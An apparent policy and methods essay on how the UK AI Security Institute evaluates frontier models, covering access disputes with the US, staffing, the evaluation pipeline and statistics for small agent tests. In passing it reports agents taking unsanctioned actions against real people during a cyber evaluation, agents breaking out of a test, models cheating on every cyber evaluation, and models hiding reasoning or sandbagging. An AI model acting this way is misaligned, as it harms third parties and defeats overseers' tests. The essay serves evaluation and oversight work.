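The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to the first Mythos and Fable, unless American agencies had already finished with those models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg on 25 September, and AISI's director,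 Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and adds Google DeepMind to the companies concerned.

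Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. This matches the interval between the two newspaper reports, but AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer. If AISI first received the model when the policy changed, it had waited about 40 days from the model's release.

During those weeks, AISI's staff could presumably still test Fable 5.1 as ordinary customers, because it was on general sale. But they had no access to the version with looser safeguards or to the model before its release, and an institute can't buy either kind of access.

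A British law might not have prevented the dispute. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while the other reports describe a request. The companies had good reason to take even a request seriously. According to Stan, Bloomberg reported that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A statute could make it illegal to sell an untested model in Britain, but it could not easily force an American company to send an unreleased model abroad against the US government's wishes. The company might respond by releasing the model in Britain later or not at all.

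Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should do more work that doesn't depend on privileged access, such as research on verification and support for British testing firms. This seems a reasonable precaution against losing that access. It would not replace early testing, though, because a government that first sees a model on release day has no time to prepare for it.

### What a short or late window does to a test

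A short access window limits sample size. Suppose a hypothetical institute has ten days, 80 agent tasks that take ten hours each, and permission to run 20 agents at a time. If the agents work day and night, they complete 480 runs, or six for each task.

In practice, engineers first have to connect the model to the test environments and find prompts and tools that suit it. If this takes five days, and the team keeps two days for reading transcripts and writing up the results, three days remain for testing. That is enough for 144 runs, fewer than two per task. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 4.5 percentage points to about 8. Both margins are too small, because they are calculated as if repeated attempts at the same task were independent.

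A team could recover some runs by spending less time on elicitation, but this would usually be a bad trade. Fewer runs make a result noisier, but the team can report the extra uncertainty. Extra runs cannot correct a score that is too low because of a bad prompt. If the purpose is to detect a dangerous ability, a noisy estimate is generally safer than one that is too low.

Review is affected most because it comes last. A reviewer who discovers on the ninth day that a broken tool spoiled a group of tasks can do little except recommend excluding them. Methodologists can avoid part of this problem by checking the plan and the tasks on an older model before the access window opens. But they can't check in advance how the new model will behave, and its behaviour is often what surprises them.

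If testers get access only after a model is released, their results arrive too late to change the decision to release it, and the developer may have a successor ready by the time they appear. Testers can, however, take several weeks, repeat their runs and ask for a proper review. Their results may be better than any they could have produced before release, and they still help governments and companies defend themselves.

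### Staff and budgets

AISI had more than 30 technical staff in May 2024, by its own account. DSIT's annual report of July 2026 gives figures of over 100 technical staff and more than 30 models tested. AISI had evaluated 16 models in its first year alone, so its technical staff has grown faster than its output of tested models. The most likely explanation is that each evaluation now takes more work.

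AISI's budget is harder to find in the government's accounts. In its estimate for 2026–27, DSIT (2026) puts AI under a heading that also includes broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. ABC News' comparison with CAISI's budget of about $10 million implies that AISI's is roughly $80 million a year.

CAISI's budget also roughly limits its size. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. CAISI can draw on other parts of NIST, but it can't match AISI's range of tests from its own resources.

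Funding and staffing vary considerably among the smaller institutes. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute in 2024, which is less per year than CAISI receives. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre began in 2022 with S$50 million and later became a safety institute. The European Commission has reported more than 125 staff at the AI Office, but many work on regulation or innovation policy, and only one unit specialises in AI safety. The capacity of Germany's virtual institute depends on how much staff time the two agencies behind it provide.

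Headcount affects an institute's methods as well as its output. An institute with 100 technical staff can probably spare six or eight for a methodology unit. One with 15 can perhaps spare one person, who will have trouble reviewing everything and no colleague to review their own work. Human uplift studies and expert red-teaming also need biologists, chemists and security specialists, and an institute can't replace them with more machine learning researchers.

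### Pay and recruitment

To attract researchers, AISI adds a technical allowance to the basic civil service salary. An AISI advertisement for research scientists, from the time when the institute belonged to the science department, gives these figures:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
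| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |

The allowance roughly doubles the salary. The department also pays 28.97% into a pension, worth £24,624 a year to someone on £85,000. The posts fall outside the government's usual pay framework for digital jobs because, according to the advertisement, they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

The laboratories still pay much more. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI commonly advertised research posts in San Francisco with salaries starting at around $300,000, before shares. AISI's top figure is about $180,000 at recent exchange rates. London salaries are generally lower than San Francisco's, but AISI competes for people who could work in either city.

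British law normally requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees this rule, can allow exceptions, such as temporary appointments of up to two years without a full competition. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries, and link this to the Commission's support for urgent and specialist recruitment.

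Such an exception lets an institute hire a specialist in weeks who might take another job during a long competition. But fewer people get the chance to apply, and a temporary appointment has to end or become permanent. AISI doesn't use exceptions for every post. It advertised the research scientist post under the normal rules of open competition, and the department could not sponsor visas through that campaign. Many of the best candidates in the field are foreign, so the visa restriction may well have lost AISI more applicants than the form of the competition did.

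### Former laboratory staff

AISI has recruited heavily from the companies whose models it tests. According to AISI, Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became the institute's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford between them. Adam Beaumont, then interim director, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ.

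People who have trained frontier models know where a developer's own tests are likely to be weak, can tell when a model is underperforming because of a poor setup, and know whom to contact at the company. This experience is hard to get anywhere else, particularly for elicitation.

Former employees of AI developers may also have conflicts of interest. Some may own shares that could lose value after a bad test result. Others may hope to return to a laboratory that pays twice as much, or be reluctant to publish harsh findings about their friends' work. An institute can require staff to declare their interests and sell their shares, and it can keep them away from a former employer's models for a period. Because there are only a few frontier developers, applying this last rule strictly could exclude the person who best understands a model from testing it.

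A methodology unit can easily arrange for someone with no connection to the developer to review the plan and the conclusions, so that the developer's former employee can still do the technical work. The institute has to make sure that its reviewers don't all come from the same few companies, or the review will be of little use.

There is little direct evidence that AISI's former laboratory staff have treated the laboratories leniently. Irving, for example, told the Guardian in October 2026 that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. But Butcher was by then describing him as a former chief scientist, so Irving's remark is weak evidence of how freely AISI's staff speak while they work there.

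His departure also illustrates the problem of turnover. Around the end of 2025 Beaumont ran AISI, Leung was its chief technology officer and Irving was its chief scientist. By October 2026 all three had left those posts, although Leung stayed on as vice-chair. Turnover is especially damaging to a methodology unit, because much of the unit's value lies in its staff's memory of which tests failed before and why. Written guidance and well-documented code preserve some of that knowledge, but probably not most of it.

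### Computing

Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 specialised chips, opened in July 2025, and AISI says it helped establish the machine. Isambard-AI belongs to the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing programme for AI, whose machines AISI shares with other researchers. DSIT's estimate for 2026–27 adds £150.3 million to one unit's budget, mainly to expand the programme and to invest in British AI. DSIT does not give separate figures for the two.

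A supercomputer is of limited help in testing closed models, because OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on servers they control, and an institute sends its prompts there. Testing is limited by the price of that use, or the free credit a developer offers, and by the number of requests the developer allows per minute. Public computing is more useful for models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because an institute can run and modify those models itself. It can also use public computing to run autograders and the simulated networks that agents attack.

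Agent tests cost far more than question sets because of how agents work. A model that answers a question reads the prompt once and writes a reply. An agent takes many steps, and before each one it normally reads the whole record of the earlier steps again. If every step adds *t* tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and the agent takes *n* steps, the model reads about

*t* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

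tokens in total. The cost therefore grows with roughly the square of the number of steps.

An agent run of 200 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens, uses about 20 million tokens in total because the model rereads the earlier steps each time. A typical exam question with its answer might need 1,000. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, a set of 1,000 exam questions costs $5, while ten runs on each of 80 agent tasks cost about $80,000. Developers usually give a large discount when a model rereads the same text, which might reduce the cost of the agent runs to around $8,000, still far more than the exam questions. Giving a model more test-time compute widens the gap further.

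Testing agents also takes time, equipment and staff that do not appear on the developer's bill. An agent has to finish one step before it starts the next, so extra machines allow more runs at once but don't shorten any single run. Each agent needs its own isolated computer or network, and after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, institutes have good reason to spend more on isolation and monitoring. Someone also has to read at least some of the transcripts.

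### Where a methodology unit competes

A methodology unit and the domain teams compete most directly during the access period, because they share the same limit on requests and the same few days. Domain teams want to run as many different tasks as possible, while methodologists want to repeat runs, compare prompts and test whether a larger computing allowance changes the score.

Methodology units and domain teams also compete for engineers. Someone who can build a reliable agent test can also build tools for analysing transcripts, and AISI would pay them from the same salary scale for either job. There is less competition for subject specialists, because a methodology unit needs few biologists. Domain teams need at least some statistical advice, but may prefer not to hire their own statisticians.

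Computing is less of a constraint outside the access period. Methodologists can develop much of their work on models that are already on sale or have published weights, when domain teams are not waiting for results. They can also reanalyse old transcripts, which needs no access to the tested model and costs far less than new runs. An institute with little money can therefore do useful methodological work if it has kept its records and has someone with time to study them.

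## How an evaluation moves through an institute

AISI does most of the work on an evaluation before it gets the model, because a week or two of access leaves no time to choose a risk and build tests for it. The table combines AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the fullest public account of the process, with AISI's research agenda and job advertisements, which help show who does each step. The last three rows are the least certain.

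| Step | Who does it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of risk | AISI's leadership, with other parts of government | A short list of risk areas |
| Threat model | Domain team and security partners | Paths from a model's abilities to a specific harm |
| Definition of what to measure | Domain team | A list of abilities, ideally with a level that would cause concern |
| Task building | Subject specialists and engineers | Tasks, scoring rules, comparison scores |
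| Elicitation | Elicitation specialists and domain team | Prompts, tools and settings for the new model |
| Runs | Domain team | Answers and transcripts |
| Scoring | Programs, autograders, human experts | A score for each run |
| Analysis | Domain team, with methodologists' tools | Estimates and draft claims |
| Internal review | Methodology unit, research directors, external advisers | Objections and corrections |
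| Report | Domain team and senior staff | Private findings for the developer and ministers |
| Publication | AISI and its department | A selection of the results |

Suppose AISI wants to know whether new models could help an inexperienced criminal break into a small company's network and steal its customer records.

### Before the model arrives

AISI chooses to evaluate risks that could cause severe harm. It prefers those where government has special expertise, as in national security, and where it would not duplicate others' work. These criteria are sensible, but they favour dangers that officials already recognise. Nobody builds a test for a risk they haven't thought of, and the later steps of an evaluation cannot correct that omission.

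The domain team then writes a threat model, a description of how someone could use an AI model to cause the harm. AISI's cyber specialists do this with partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre. They list the skills an AI model would need and estimate how much expertise the attacker would need to get the model to use them. AISI's Autonomous Systems team has borrowed techniques from nuclear power and aviation, including fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could lead to it. In the invented case, the criminal has to find a way into the network, obtain a password, reach the right server and copy the records unnoticed.

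The usual error in threat modelling is to miss one of the ways an attacker could succeed. If models are bad at obtaining passwords, the team may conclude that the risk is low, although a criminal could buy stolen passwords instead. The test tasks can easily have the same gap, because the same people often work on the threat model and the tasks. For example, the job in AISI's *Cyber Security researcher* advertisement includes helping to design the threat model, building test environments with engineers and coordinating the experts who probe models by hand.

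Next, the team has to define what it will measure. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for CAISI, Keller, Steed and Bergman point out that evaluators often claim to have measured a broad ability such as mathematical reasoning when they have measured accuracy on a set of maths problems. In the invented case, breaking into the network unaided is a different ability from coaching a beginner through it. If the threat is a beginner, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with such users. AISI also wants to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold, but in 2024 it was still working towards this.

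Specialists and engineers then build the tasks. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so results on a few tasks from one area are weak evidence of performance in the others. It also suggests giving partial credit for intermediate milestones, so that evaluators can see each new model getting further than the last even if none completes the full break-in. The team also needs comparison scores from people or older models. For human participants, it has to decide how much time they get, whether they may use the internet and whether to pay them to try hard.

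A task can also be broken. In a serious case in July 2026, agents in an AISI cyber evaluation took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies several causes. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the intended limits. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access, which it had judged an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Its security team noticed unusual network traffic through general monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation itself. AISI now also checks that tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route. These checks improve measurement as well as safety, because evaluators could otherwise mistake failure on an unsolvable task for a lack of skill.

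AISI writes and approves the whole evaluation plan before it connects the new model. The plan includes a draft of the report with the headline claims AISI expects to make. AISI compares this to preregistration, the practice in medicine and psychology of recording a study's plan before collecting data. Planning this way stops a team from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result, and it lets reviewers object while the team can still change the design. Medical researchers normally put their plans in a public register, where anyone can compare them with the published studies, but AISI keeps its plans internal, so only insiders can check whether a team followed them.

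### When the model arrives

The plan leaves the final prompts and settings open, because the team can't know which will suit a model it hasn't used yet. This makes elicitation the step with the most room for judgement. A team will understate the model's ability if it stops too early, and overstate it if it tries many prompts on the test tasks and reports the best score. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40% with any of ten prompts, and the team tries each prompt once on 50 tasks. If the ten scores vary independently, the best will average about 51% by luck. AISI guards against this by tuning prompts on one set of tasks and testing on another.

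In 2024, AISI described three tiers of testing, a system it called a pilot and an ideal it had yet to reach. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they suggest a worrying increase in ability, standard tests follow. These include manual elicitation and some expert probing, and take another week or two. Elevated tests can include full expert red-teaming and human uplift studies, and can take several weeks. All three tiers would take about a month or more, which is longer than testers often have access to a model.

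The tiers save effort, but whether a model gets the better tests depends on its results in the lightest ones. AISI listed false negatives from the light tests as an open scientific question. Setting a low threshold for running the standard tests would partly address the problem. The institute would run some of them unnecessarily, but that is better than missing a dangerous ability.

AISI warns that ordinary faults during the runs, such as a crashed tool, can make a pass rate understate an agent's real ability. This is one reason its staff now analyse transcripts as well as scores.

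Scoring adds errors when the task has no single correct string. AISI has subject experts write a marking guide for the autograder and compares the autograder's marks with human ones. Even a fairly good autograder can change a result. If 20% of a model's answers are right, and the autograder accepts 10% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones, the reported score is 27%. More runs would not correct this, because the error goes in the same direction each time.

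### From scores to ministers

The domain team turns the scores into claims, and the most common mistake at this stage is probably claiming too much. For example, AISI's early tests of criminal misuse covered only single exchanges in text, so they provide little evidence about how much a model would help a criminal who keeps asking follow-up questions.

Internal reviewers look for this kind of gap. In the invented case, they might ask whether a 30% success rate by an agent working alone supports any conclusion about beginners, when no beginner took part. They might also ask whether most of the failures come from one badly built server. The typical error at this step is reviewing too late, when the report is due and reviewers can change little except its wording.

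AISI then gives its findings to the developer. In 2024 it said that it offered this feedback without any warranty of accuracy. AISI has to tell the company enough to fix a weakness, but not so much that the company can train its next model on the test. A developer that isn't told the method may reasonably doubt the finding.

Qualifications are the part of a result most often lost on the way to ministers. A 30% success rate on simulated networks with no defenders can easily become "the model can hack companies" in a one-page briefing. The teams that produced the results seem to do much of this communication themselves. AISI's *Expression of Interest* for its Red Team, which looks for vulnerabilities in frontier systems, describes the team as sharing findings directly with companies, British officials and allied governments. The *Expression of Interest* for the Chem-Bio team lists turning findings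 into recommendations for companies and government as part of the work. Neither document describes a methodologist checking the message before the team sends it.

Publication comes last and covers only some of the results. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives transparency and better public debate as reasons for publishing AISI's findings. But AISI said from the start that it would publish only a selection, with restrictions on commercial and national security information. This selection is a source of error, because readers can't tell whether the unpublished results agree with the published ones.

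### AISI's two general teams

The AI Security Institute listed six risk areas in its May 2025 research agenda: cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Two general teams worked across them.

Capabilities Post-Training did elicitation. It built agents and tools for domain teams to use and adapted them to each new model in the short period before release. At the time, its agent had the best known score on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. In the path above, this team's work falls mostly between the model's arrival and the main runs, and it protects against results that are too low.

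Science of Evaluations, AISI's methodology unit, has a broader role. It stress-tests the claims, analyses and experimental designs that AISI uses, builds tools for analysing results, and runs experiments on whether common testing practices are reliable. It therefore has reason to be involved in planning, analysing and reporting an evaluation. When the team was new, AISI described it in a job advertisement as an independent voice only on AISI's own testing.

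Outsiders can see much more of the tool-building than of the reviewing. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page listed five publications between December 2024 and October 2025, on long written tasks, statistical modelling, autograders, elicitation and transcripts. All five are about methods rather than particular AISI evaluations, so there is no public example of the unit telling colleagues that a claim was too strong. This may well happen often in private.

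The unit still existed in 2026. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, describes Cozmin Ududec as the unit's current head in his winter 2026 cohort profile, *Coz Ududec*. AISI also filed Pilditch's 2026 paper *Knowing When to Stop*, about when testers can safely end a series of runs, under the Science of Evaluations label.

Ududec, the unit's head, had earlier helped lead the team responsible for AISI's pre-deployment testing. He presumably knows better than almost anyone where those tests tend to go wrong, but he may also have to criticise procedures he helped set up. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small.

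The teams around the unit have changed more. According to AISI's *Expression of Interest* for the cyber and autonomous systems team, the two areas are now combined. The team builds evaluations, runs pre-deployment tests and investigates odd behaviour such as models cheating. The Capabilities Post-Training team is harder to trace. AISI published its 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments under Science of Evaluations, and the Chem-Bio team now builds its own elicitation tools, so elicitation work has probably spread across several teams, even if Capabilities Post-Training still exists.

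Responsibility for checking the quality of tests has also spread across teams. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement of 2026 describes a Model Transparency team that studies whether evaluations stay reliable when models can recognise a test or hide their reasoning, and passes its findings to AISI's evaluation teams. In July, AISI published a finding under the Red Team's name that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The 2025 picture of domain teams beside two general teams is therefore only partly right today. Having several teams look for faults is good, but each may assume that another has checked the statistics or the scoring.

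### CAISI and Australia

CAISI, now called CAISSI, mixes the two arrangements. According to its careers page, updated in September 2026, its Applied Systems team is responsible for vetting measurement instruments, which includes checking whether a benchmark measures the right ability and predicts anything useful. The same team also runs field tests and studies of how much AI raises productivity, so it has its own measurements to defend. The Cyber and Chem/Bio teams work on improving methods in their own areas, and a Frontier Assessment team designs new ways to measure partial progress on hard tasks.

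Unlike AISI, CAISI has a parent agency with many measurement scientists. A NIST statistician who works on chemical measurement, for example, has no stake in an AI result and no AI deadline. CAISI can ask such people for help, but Keller and colleagues describe it as one of several NIST groups in the field and don't set out any formal duty to review its work. CAISI also reports directly to NIST's director, who in July became CAISI's acting head as well. If a CAISI tester and a NIST statistician had disagreed at that time, both chains of command would eventually have led to the same person.

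Australia's institute began work in 2026 with a budget of about A$30 million, and it does not appear to have a separate methodology unit. In May it agreed with AISI to collaborate on best practice in evaluation and to share research findings. A small institute can get good methods this way. It can check its own results cheaply by assigning each evaluation one reviewer from staff who did not work on it, and by asking a partner institute to read the plan. The partner would need permission to see sensitive tasks, and it could easily overlook faults in a method it had supplied.

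### Separate or embedded methodologists

AISI has used embedding for other technical work from the beginning. In January 2024 it advertised for research engineers to be embedded across all its research teams. This makes sense for engineering because tools have to suit the task.

An embedded methodologist helps most while the team builds its tasks. At weekly meetings, they will hear that an environment crashes or that specialists disagree about an answer, which the final report may not mention. But they also want the evaluation to finish on time and may have their name on it. The time pressure is increasing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that evaluations are getting longer while rapid model releases leave less time to run them.

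A separate reviewer is free of that pressure, but one who joins only at the end may notice only what any statistician could see, such as a missing margin of error. In its early advertisement, AISI tried to combine both roles by asking staff to be independent but also to work closely with the teams that run the evaluations, learn the details and propose improvements.

A methodologist's formal separation probably matters less than when they first see the work. A separate unit that approves the plan before access begins avoids most of the lateness problem. An institute can address the lack of domain knowledge by rotating people. With six methodologists and six domain teams, for example, each methodologist could join one team and review the reports of another. Nobody would sign off tasks they had helped to design, and every reviewer would have recent experience of building some. But the six methodologists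 would have little time left to invent new methods, which is also part of the unit's job.

### Who can hold up a report

AISI has not said publicly who can delay or amend an evaluation report. Its 2024 account describes staff reviewing and approving plans and draft reports, with feedback from research directors and external advisers, but it does not name who approves them or explain what happens when a reviewer objects. The research agenda does not give Science of Evaluations a veto, so it could be "an independent voice" and still be overruled every time.

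This gap is significant because if the head of a domain team can overrule the methodologists, their influence depends on persuasion and on how busy everyone is. But if the methodologists had a full veto, a cautious reviewer could hold back a warning about a dangerous model until after its release. A reasonable compromise would let the director decide quickly but require any unresolved objection to be attached to the report, so that the minister and the developer see it. AISI may already do something like this.

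It is also unclear how far people outside the technical teams can intervene. AISI is part of a government department, so ministers could presumably delay a publication. A developer might ask for changes to protect trade secrets, and those changes can also soften a conclusion.

### Secrecy as a problem of method

In February 2024 AISI said it kept the details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation". That worry is reasonable, both for AISI's tests and for the classified American cyber tests. The worst case is that a developer trains a model to fail the tests, because that would hide an ability that a criminal could later recover.

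As a result, outsiders can't read the tasks, rerun the analysis or argue about whether the test measures what it should, as scientific reviewers normally do. Internal reviewers have to do much of this instead. AISI's external advisers help, but its 2024 account doesn't name them, so readers can't judge how independent they are. The problem is worst in chemistry and biology, where a wrong result could be especially harmful, because the 2025 agenda leaves out the details of that work entirely.

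Secrecy can hamper internal reviewers too. AISI divides its staff into groups with named lists, and people see only what they need for their role. It gives each main company and each pre-deployment exercise its own code name. These protections are sensible for an unreleased model, but a methodologist who is not on the relevant list can't read the transcripts. A separate methodology unit therefore needs standing access to every exercise, or it will review only what the domain team chooses to show it.

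The AI Security Institute (AISI) has become more open about its software. In 2024 it published Inspect, the framework in which it writes its tests, and in June 2026 it released an Engineering Playbook that covers the wider system for running and isolating evaluations. Outsiders can now check much of this system, but they still can't check whether the secret tasks are any good.

An institute could publish much more about its evaluations without revealing any test questions. For example, it could report how many tasks the testers excluded and whether a reviewer disagreed with the conclusion, since neither detail would help anyone game the test. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report describe the auditor, the scope, the methodology, the access to resources, the integrity of the process and how reviewers checked it. The paper found that most existing reports omit important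 context such as the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest, so AISI is not unusual in this. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop STREAM, a reporting standard that begins with chemical and biological benchmarks. It is meant for the reports that accompany AI models, but an institute could adopt much of it.

AISI has also published some of the tasks in AgentHarm, a set of tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, and kept the rest secret. Researchers can criticise the public tasks, and AISI uses both parts to test models before release and can compare the scores. If the two parts are equally difficult and a model refuses far more often on the public tasks, its developer has probably trained it on them, deliberately or not.

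## Statistics for small and uneven tests

A test of an AI agent usually yields few results, and many of them come from repeating the same tasks. The standard formula for a margin of error assumes many independent results, so it makes agent scores look more certain than they are. Statisticians in other sciences worked out most of the remedies decades ago, and methodologists at AISI and NIST have been adapting them to AI testing.

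### Few tasks, many repeats

A single agent task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, *HiBayES*, 2025), and building one takes specialists' time. Evaluators therefore tend to have a few dozen tasks and run each several times. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), for example, reports three runs of one agent on each of 26 engineering design tasks.

Repeated runs of a task use the same server, flaw and prompt, so a model that can exploit the flaw will probably succeed every time, and one that can't will probably keep failing. Luettgau and colleagues found this pattern in GAIA, a public test of AI assistants, where on most tasks a model either passed all its attempts or failed all of them. When results are this consistent, a second attempt adds almost no information to the first.

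A model's results on different tasks can also be correlated. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for this made the standard error of Anthropic models' DROP scores about three times as large. Several cyber tasks on the same simulated network would cause the same problem.

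### Forty tasks, five runs each

Suppose an agent attempts 40 tasks five times each and succeeds in 60% of the 200 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

The 95% interval is about twice that on either side, so the result would be 60%, give or take 7 points.

To allow for repeats, evaluators need the intraclass correlation, written ρ. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than from luck within a task. At ρ = 0, one run of a task says nothing about the next. At ρ = 1, all runs of a task end the same way. If each result has variance σ², the average of *m* runs of one task has variance

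(σ² / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI editing of program files, uses the same correction. With five runs and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 200 runs are therefore equivalent to about 67 independent runs. The standard error rises to 3.5 × √3 = 6.0 points, and the interval widens to about ±12 points, from 48% to 72%.

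A correlation of 0.5 between repeated runs of the same question is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran models 64 times on each GAIA question and found values from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. They treat a high value as good because it means that the agent behaves consistently, but it also means that repeats add little information. Their formula for the standard error leaves this out, although a later formula in the paper gives the correct variance.

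Extra tasks reduce the uncertainty much more than extra runs do. These figures assume a 60% success rate and ρ = 0.5:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 5 runs each | 200 | 6.0 points |
| 40 tasks, 50 runs each | 2,000 | 5.5 points |
| 100 tasks, 2 runs each | 200 | 4.2 points |
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 3.5 points |

Running the same tasks ten times as often gains half a point. But adding tasks means building them, which may cost more than the runs.

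The correction also changes the earlier example of an institute with ten days of access and 80 tasks. Treating the runs as independent gave a margin of about 4.5 points for 480 runs and about 8 points for 144. With ρ = 0.5, the margins are about 8 and 10 points. Losing most of the access period to setup therefore reduces precision less than it first appeared, because the institute mainly loses repeat runs of the same tasks.

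Repeats are more useful for comparing setups. If testers want to know which of several prompts works best on a particular task, the number of tasks doesn't matter. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives the reliability of an average over *n* runs as *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is now the share of variation that comes from real differences between setups. If that share is 0.5, four runs per setup give a reliability of 0.8.

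Testers should compare two models task by task. Suppose both models do the same 40 tasks, and each model's score has a standard error of 6 points. If the testers treat the two scores as independent, they will calculate a standard error of 8.5 points for the difference. But if the models' scores on individual tasks correlate at 0.5, because the same tasks are hard for both, the correct figure is 6.0. A 15-point lead is then statistically significant, though it would be inconclusive with a standard error of 8.5. *evalci* (2026), a free software package, does these paired and clustered calculations using existing methods.

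Even so, a test with 40 tasks can reliably detect only large differences. With a standard error of 6 points, the true difference has to be about 17 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An institute that relies on such a test will miss a 10-point increase in a dangerous ability more often than it detects it.

The usual formula is also misleading when a model never succeeds. After 20 failures in 20 runs, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the testers had proved that the model can't do the task. A model with a 10% success rate would still fail 20 independent runs in a row about 12% of the time.

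### What the score is supposed to describe

An evaluator can use a score to describe how well a model does on the 40 tasks in a test or how well it would do on similar tasks, and these two uses need different margins of error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

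In the example, half of the variation comes from differences between tasks. If only these 40 tasks matter, that half does not add uncertainty, and the standard error is √(0.12 / 200), or 2.4 points. If the tasks represent a wider population, the standard error is 6.0 points. Treating the runs as independent gives 3.5 points, which is wrong in both cases.

*PhysDesignBench* shows how narrow the first kind of interval can be. With the tasks held fixed, the 95% interval for one agent's average score runs from 0.305 to 0.326, out of a maximum of 1. That is precise for three runs of 26 tasks, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do on other design problems.

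Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and their co-authors tested the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy on 22 frontier models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can therefore beat another on a benchmark without the result showing that it is better at the underlying ability. NIST doesn't prescribe one measure, but it asks evaluators to say which one they use.

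An institute usually wants to estimate generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the larger population of tasks that the test represents, because real attacks will target systems outside the test. The calculation assumes that the test tasks are a random sample from that population, but specialists choose cyber tasks, often because they are interesting or convenient to build. The interval for generalized accuracy therefore reflects the uncertainty better than the narrower interval for the test tasks alone, but it is probably still too narrow.

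NIST prefers the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. If its assumptions hold, it gives scores similar to a simple average but with narrower uncertainty intervals. It can also reveal problems in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found that the difficulty ratings assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for AI models. In another benchmark, models averaged about 83% on both simple-table and formal-logic questions, but their answers to any one logic question were less consistent, so the logic section needs more repeats.

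### Hierarchical models and HiBayES

AISI published its own version of this approach, HiBayES, in May 2025, nine months before NIST. HiBayES is a method and software package for fitting hierarchical models, which estimate results at several levels at once. In a cyber evaluation, the levels might be runs within a task, tasks within an area such as web security, and areas within cyber ability as a whole. The same analysis can include several AI models.

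Without such a model, evaluators have two simple options. They can lump all the results together, which hides differences between areas, or analyse each area separately, which leaves some areas with hardly any data. A hierarchical model does something in between, called partial pooling. It pulls each area's score towards the overall average, and pulls harder where there is less data. In a simplified form, the area's own score gets the weight

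τ² / (τ² + σ² / *n*),

where τ is the typical spread between areas, σ² is the variance of a single result and *n* is the number of independent results in the area. The overall average gets the rest of the weight.

Suppose the overall average is 60%, areas typically differ from it by 10 points, and a model succeeds at nine of ten web security tasks. With σ² = 0.24, the area's own score of 90% gets a weight of 0.29, so the estimate is about 69%. If the model had succeeded at 90 of 100 tasks, the weight would be 0.81 and the estimate about 84%.

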